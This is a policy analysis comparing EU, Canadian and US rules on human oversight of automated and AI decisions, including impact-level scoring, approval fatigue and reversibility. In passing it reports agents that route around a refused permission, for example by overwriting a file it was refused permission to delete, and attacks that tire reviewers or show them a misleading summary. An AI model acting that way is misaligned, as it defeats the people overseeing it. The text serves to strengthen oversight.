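A delay helps only if someone reviews the decision during it, so the office requires confirmation for payments. Delays can also cause harm, for example by holding up a letter that tells a family where to collect emergency money. Archiving keeps personal data for longer, which is a problem if the claimant has asked the office to erase it.

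Sorting by action can also miss harmful sequences. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post promoting an open-source oversight tool on a European Commission forum, gives the example of an agent that reads data, exports it and then deletes it. Each step may look harmless, but together they are a typical pattern of data theft. The post concludes that the system must record a decision to permit each consequential action, deny it or send it to a human. That goes beyond the wording of Article 14, though the power to override an output "in any particular situation" gives it some support. One reply objected that constant checks would amount to permanent suspicion and make agents much less useful. Another compared the idea to banks, which score every transaction automatically and have staff examine only a small fraction. That is a fair answer to the objection if the scores are good enough.

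### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests for approval stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command but not the files it would change. Some reports involved both. Because these are reports of problems, they don't show how often approval prevents one.

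In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners in both the interviews and the survey also said they had given up on reviewing information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust, and a provider shouldn't treat it as evidence that users want fewer checks. The paper suggests stronger warnings or an additional confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, but not for deleting something the user can easily restore.

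According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. These companies sell agents and benefit from fewer interruptions, but the evidence from users also supports their claims. The paper also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

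When the agent asks for approval less often, it matters more which actions it asks about. If the agent decides which actions are irreversible, it will skip the check whenever it wrongly judges an action to be reversible. The office can avoid this by enforcing the list with ordinary software that the agent can't change. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes, however, that agents are designed to look for another path when a user refuses permission. An agent refused permission to delete a file might overwrite it with an empty one. A refusal should cover the effect, such as losing the file's content, and not just the command.

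*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that reviewers rotate between tasks, regularly do the work without AI, and have their past approvals audited. It also recommends that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve. In the housing benefit office, that would rule out an official whose bonus depends on how many claims the agent closes.

### Deployments that are hard to reverse

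An organisation's decision to use an AI system can also be hard to reverse. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics panel, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, addressed this in a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They accept faster progress for lower-risk applications, but want more rigorous testing, closer human oversight and working safeguards for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments". The word "or" means that a deployment that is hard to reverse calls for caution even if the system is neither high-risk nor highly autonomous. The statement is advice and does not change what Article 14 requires.

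The advisers also warn that people, organisations and societies are becoming more dependent on AI. Suppose the housing benefit office hands all its claims to the agent and dismisses most of its caseworkers. Two years later, officials discover a serious fault. They can press the stop button, but too few caseworkers would be left to process the claims, and families who need money would wait for months. The office could have kept the stop button usable by starting in one district and keeping enough trained staff to take the work back.

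## Rules that tie the human decision to the level of impact

Canada's federal government sorts the systems it uses for its own decisions by how hard their effects are to undo, and at the upper levels it requires a human to make the final decision. US federal agencies also have stricter duties when they use AI with serious effects, but they have more freedom to decide what the human does. Article 14 does not sort high-risk systems by how hard their effects are to undo. It also applies to private companies, whereas the Canadian and US rules bind only government bodies.

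### The Canadian procedure

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. It covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgment in an administrative decision about a client, including simple rule-based software as well as AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision.

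At the start of the design phase, the department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The score from its answers sets an impact level from I to IV, which determines many of the department's duties. Before launch, the department completes the questionnaire again to check that its answers match the system it built, and publishes the results. It must then update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

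The 2023 version of the directive defines the levels as follows.

| Level | Likely impact | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system may | No special approval |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may | No special approval |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | The department's deputy head |
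| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human | The Treasury Board |

At Levels III and IV, a human must also intervene at specific points in the process. In the terms used earlier, the official is a gate, because the department can't issue a decision without her. This is stricter than the pre-harm reading of Article 14, which requires only that a human be able to step in. At Levels I and II, the directive is closer to the lifecycle reading, since the department can let decisions take effect and correct mistakes later.

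### From the questionnaire to a level

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total. Questions about data account for up to 55 points and questions about impact for up to 52. The remaining questions concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

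Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department reduces the risks, for example by consulting people, checking data quality or protecting privacy. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool lowers its risk score by 15%. The tool then converts the result into a percentage of the maximum risk score. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II up to 50% and Level III up to 75%.

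One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a system that helps manage work on employment insurance claims. The department selected "analysing large data sets to categorise, process and triage content" as the system's capability. This and its other answers gave the system 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. On the current scale, 29 points are 38% of the mitigation maximum, too few to reduce the risk score. The 30 risk points are about 18% of the maximum of 169, which puts the system at Level I, the level the department published. The directive therefore did not require the department to involve a human in each decision, get an outside review or notify clients.

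The department relies on other safeguards. Its Integrity Service Branch reviews undeclared contentious issues to ensure accuracy and fairness, and an officer recalculates a claim if the client asks about their file. The recalculation is a form of redress that helps only clients who suspect a mistake.

A related project shows why scores are hard to compare. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that ranks a backlog of claim recalculations gives a score of 27, three points lower, but places the system at Level II. A score of 27 exceeds 25% of the maximum only if the maximum is below 108, while a score of 30 stays within 25% only if the maximum is at least 120. The two assessments therefore seem to have used versions of the questionnaire with different scales. According to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the officials in charge of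 the assessment call it a work in progress. An update to the questionnaire could thus change a system's level even if the system and its effects stay the same.

### How much reversibility affects the score

The scoring does not guarantee that a system with irreversible effects will be at Level IV, even though the definitions suggest it would be. The total score decides the level, and reversibility is only one part of that total. A system that received all 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score 31% and be at Level II. It would need about 35 more points from the other areas to reach Level III. Most systems with such serious effects would probably get many of those points, for instance because they use personal data.

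An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page distinguished the impact levels by reversibility and expected duration. The May 2026 version adds the system's context and the risk associated with its data. The new description fits the scoring better, but it also makes it clearer that a hard-to-reverse effect does not by itself trigger a human decision.

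The deduction for mitigation can remove the requirement for a human decision. Suppose a system that stops disability payments has 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, its risk score falls to about 81, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II. The same can happen to any system with a risk score between about 87 and 99. Some credit is fair, because a department that tests its data and consults the people affected may well make fewer mistakes, but good privacy protection does not make it easier to undo an eviction after a wrongly stopped payment.

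### The 2025 amendments and the duty on recourse

Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main improvements as greater transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. It mentions no transition period. After the previous amendments in April 2023, existing systems had a year to meet the new requirements and new ones had six months, according to the dates in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019).

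For the directive's fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes that a human still make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but also review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. At Levels I and II, humans would take part in quality assurance and be able to override decisions, a power that the 2023 text did not expressly require at those levels. The override power would bring the lower levels closer to Article 14(4)(d).

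Departments would also have to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use these records to correct the system. The records could also show whether officials ever disagree with it. The final text may differ from the proposals, and the tool's current page numbers some of the duties differently. On that page, though, the extent of human involvement still increases with the impact level.

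The 2023 text requires departments to provide clients with "any applicable recourse options that are available to them". This ensures that people hear about existing appeals but does not create new ones. The proposals would have required recourse to be timely, effective and easy to access, but set no deadline. Whether "timely" meant two weeks or two months would matter a great deal to a household that could lose its home after three weeks without its benefit.

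### What the published assessments reveal

Departments publish their assessments on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, so anyone can read the answers and the score, and question particular answers. The entries include tools for work permits, study permit extensions and emergency travel from Ukraine, and the use of face recognition in the passport programme.

However, the portal's listings give the publisher, dates and keywords but not the impact level, so they don't show how many systems reach Levels III and IV. The two employment insurance systems were at Levels I and II. An assessment by Canada's immigration department (IRCC, 2023) lists requirements that match Level II. Three examples are too few to estimate how often the rule on final human decisions applies. If most systems are at the lower two levels, departments may be automating mainly minor decisions, or they may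 be scoring serious ones too low.

Published assessments are also weak evidence of compliance, because a department that never completed one does not appear in the list. Under the 2024 proposals, the Secretariat would have published an annual summary of what departments report, which could help if it compared the assessments with a full inventory of systems.

### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

In 2024, under President Biden, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, which instructed US federal agencies on how to use AI. It called for extra safeguards for two categories of AI. Langevin (2026) explains in *Who Governs Government AI?* that AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for decisions with legally significant effects on, for example, civil liberties or access to housing. It was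 "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect things such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure.

The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, on 3 April 2025 according to the software company FairNow (2025). The new memo, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, has a single category, "high-impact" AI. An AI use is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists some uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular one is not.

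OMB states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The Canadian directive likewise still applies when an officer decides. But the words "principal basis" leave some room for argument, because an agency whose officers read the AI's output together with five other documents could claim that the output was only one factor. In the SCHUFA case, the European Court of Justice similarly asked whether the lender drew strongly on the score.

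The table compares the main duties, based mostly on Langevin's analysis.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Testing | Before deployment, to confirm that benefits are real and risks manageable | Before deployment, with a plan to reduce risks |
| Independent review | By the agency's Chief AI Officer or an advisory board | By someone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
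| Monitoring | Continuous | Periodic, as the agency decides |
| Human oversight | Training, and additional oversight of decisions that affect rights or safety | Training, and additional oversight of high-impact uses |
| After a decision | Notice, human consideration and remedies | Human review and appeal |
| Opting out | Available for rights-impacting AI | No general right |

Neither memorandum requires a human to make the final decision in every serious case. According to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, M-25-21 calls for agencies to ensure human oversight and build in fail-safes that reduce the risk of significant harm. M-24-10 already required a fail-safe for decisions where a person could not practicably intervene at once. For example, a benefits system could leave payments unchanged when data are missing. Like the automatic limits in algorithmic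 trading, such a fail-safe acts before harm occurs, and it gives an official time to review the case.

Langevin also describes a shift from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterwards. M-24-10 required agencies to identify and reduce discrimination, while M-25-21 requires them to document possible effects on civil rights and offer remedies to people already harmed. In this reference's terms, part of the protection has moved from oversight to redress, although the new memorandum calls for timely human review.

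### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

Under M-25-21, an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more minimum practices for a specific AI application. The officer must find in writing that complying would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm each year that the waiver is still justified. M-24-10 also allowed waivers and required agencies to report them.

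M-25-21 also exempts pilot programmes of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices. The Chief AI Officer must approve each pilot, people should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. Small trials are a good way to find faults, but a claimant who loses her benefit in a trial of 200 people is harmed as much as she would be in a full rollout, so an agency should still protect participants from irreversible effects.

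Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". "Safely" matters for the same reason as the safe halt in Article 14(4)(e), because simply switching off a benefits system might stop everyone's payments.

In March 2026 Langevin still described M-25-21 as the current guidance. Agencies had published most of their compliance plans in September and October 2025. Of the four agencies she examined, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration did not disclose whether they had granted waivers, while the Department of Labor and an agency that supervises offenders in Washington did not expect to need any. The supervision agency was still developing its procedure for waivers and for high-impact AI. The plans describe what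 agencies intend to do but give little evidence of how often an official has stopped or changed an AI-based decision.

Agencies' record on earlier AI rules gives reason to doubt that they will all meet the new requirements. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under key federal AI rules and found that nearly half of agencies had not published required inventories. Some agencies may have acted without leaving public evidence, so the 40% figure could understate compliance. Langevin expects smaller agencies with few technical staff to have the most trouble meeting the new requirements, even though some of them make decisions about people on low incomes.

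### The three approaches side by side

The Canadian column uses the 2023 text of the directive.

| | Canada's directive | US memorandum M-25-21 | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the system | The department, with a questionnaire | The agency, starting from a list of presumed high-impact uses | The provider first, using categories in the Act |
| What triggers a final human decision | Level III or IV | No general trigger | No general trigger, but two people must confirm a remote biometric match |
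| How reversibility counts | It defines the levels and adds to the score | It is not part of the trigger | It can affect which measures are proportionate |
| What follows afterwards | Monitoring, an explanation and existing routes of appeal | Monitoring, human review and appeal | Overseers can reverse outputs; other articles add monitoring and explanation |
| What happens on breach | Measures the Treasury Board chooses under the Financial Administration Act | The agency must stop using the AI function | Orders to correct or withdraw the system, and fines |

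Under the AI Act, a large company that breaches its duties as a provider or deployer can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined. In Canada, the 2024 proposals left out the directive's section on consequences. Government departments may therefore face less financial pressure than companies under any of the three systems, although a welfare agency can do as much harm as a bank.

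### What a fixed rule makes clearer

An official who knows her department's system is at Level III knows she has to decide each case before the decision takes effect. Under Article 14, a deployer has to work out from the risks, the system's autonomy and the context whether a review two weeks later is enough, and another deployer with the same system may reach a different conclusion. A fixed rule is also easier for claimants to check, because they can ask whether a human made the final decision without having to argue about proportionality.

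The drawback is a sharp boundary between levels, because a few points on a questionnaire are a weak reason to treat systems so differently. Suppose a Canadian department used the software from the earlier example, which proposes 10,000 benefit suspensions in one batch. With a score of 84 points, just under 50%, the system would be at Level II and all the suspensions could take effect without a human. With 87 points, it would be at Level III and an official would have to decide each one, which would take about 830 hours at five minutes per file.

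The level also applies to the whole system, even though the consequences of its decisions can vary, for example with a household's savings. Article 14 lets the agency hold only the riskier suspensions, or hold suspensions but not payment increases. At Level III, a Canadian official must make the final decision even when the system proposes to grant everything the applicant asked for, so eligible people may wait longer for money they need.

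Canada's rule can be simple partly because the directive covers only administrative decisions, most of which can wait for an official. The AI Act also covers robot-assisted surgery and the triage of emergency patients, where delay can be dangerous. Copying the Canadian rule into Article 14 for every system with irreversible effects would require human approval in some situations where nobody has time to give it.

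### Departments that score themselves

A department that would need 830 hours of staff time at Level III has a reason to prefer Level II. It could reach Level II without lying, because many answers call for judgment, such as how long an effect will last, and an official under pressure may choose the more convenient one. The instructions make this worse, because departments should select the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which is correct. A department that has never studied how its decisions affect disabled clients could score lower than one that has studied this and found a problem. If unknown answers received the highest score instead, departments would have a reason to find out.

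Canada's peer reviews are a partial safeguard. The Government of Canada (2025) guide requires a peer review for systems at Levels II, III and IV, with at least one expert at Levels II and III. In IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, data scientists from Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, checked the immigration department's assessment and the quality of its system. They worked for the same government but had no direct stake in the project.

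Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that underestimates a system's risks enough to rate it Level I also avoids the review that might have revealed the mistake. Randomly checking Level I assessments would solve much of this problem with little effort.

The US and EU rules share this weakness. Under M-25-21, an independent reviewer can't be on the system's development team but can work for the agency that wants to use the system. Under the AI Act, providers assess most of the systems in Annex III themselves and are the first to judge which oversight measures are proportionate. They have no score to lower with convenient answers, but they may find it just as easy to write a convenient justification. Canada at least publishes the answers and how the score was calculated, so outsiders can find doubtful answers more easily.

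### A final decision that settles very little

The Polish clerks changed only 0.58% of profiles, which suggests that a human who signs the final decision may add nothing. The Canadian rule specifies who decides, but a department could comply even if the official had 20 seconds per file. The directive also requires training courses at Level III, and recurring courses at Level IV with proof that staff have completed them, but trained officials still need time and the relevant documents.

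A human may also make the final decision after software has settled part of the question. According to IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* (PGWPs are work permits for graduates), the software can determine that an applicant in a routine case is eligible. An officer then checks whether the applicant is still admissible to Canada and makes the final decision.

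The division of work is sensible in this case. If the software doesn't approve an applicant's eligibility, an officer can review it and still approve it, so the automated step mainly speeds up favourable decisions. If the software could also find applicants ineligible and the officer checked only admissibility, a mistaken refusal could go unreviewed even though a human made the final decision.

A person who decides on the system's proposals also can't correct its failure to make one. Langevin gives the example of a US programme in which a model identifies veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Even careful review of every flagged case doesn't help a veteran the model has missed. To find such people, the agency has to check a sample of unflagged records or give clinicians another way to identify veterans in danger. A rule that covers only the final decision doesn't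 require either step.

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider or deployer can't satisfy it with an official's signature if the official had no realistic chance of noticing an error. The Canadian rule is better at establishing when a human has to act, but Article 14 gives a court more reason to ask whether the human's action could prevent harm. An agency could use both by requiring a human decision when the effects are hard to reverse and planting errors to test whether officials catch them.

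The EU could add a clearer rule on timing through a technical standard, without amending Article 14. In *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects many of the Act's technical standards, including those on human oversight, by late 2026. A standard could require human approval whenever a wrong decision would be irreversible and waiting would be safe, whatever the system's other risks. Unlike the Canadian score, this rule would not let a department offset an irreversible effect with good answers about data and consultation.
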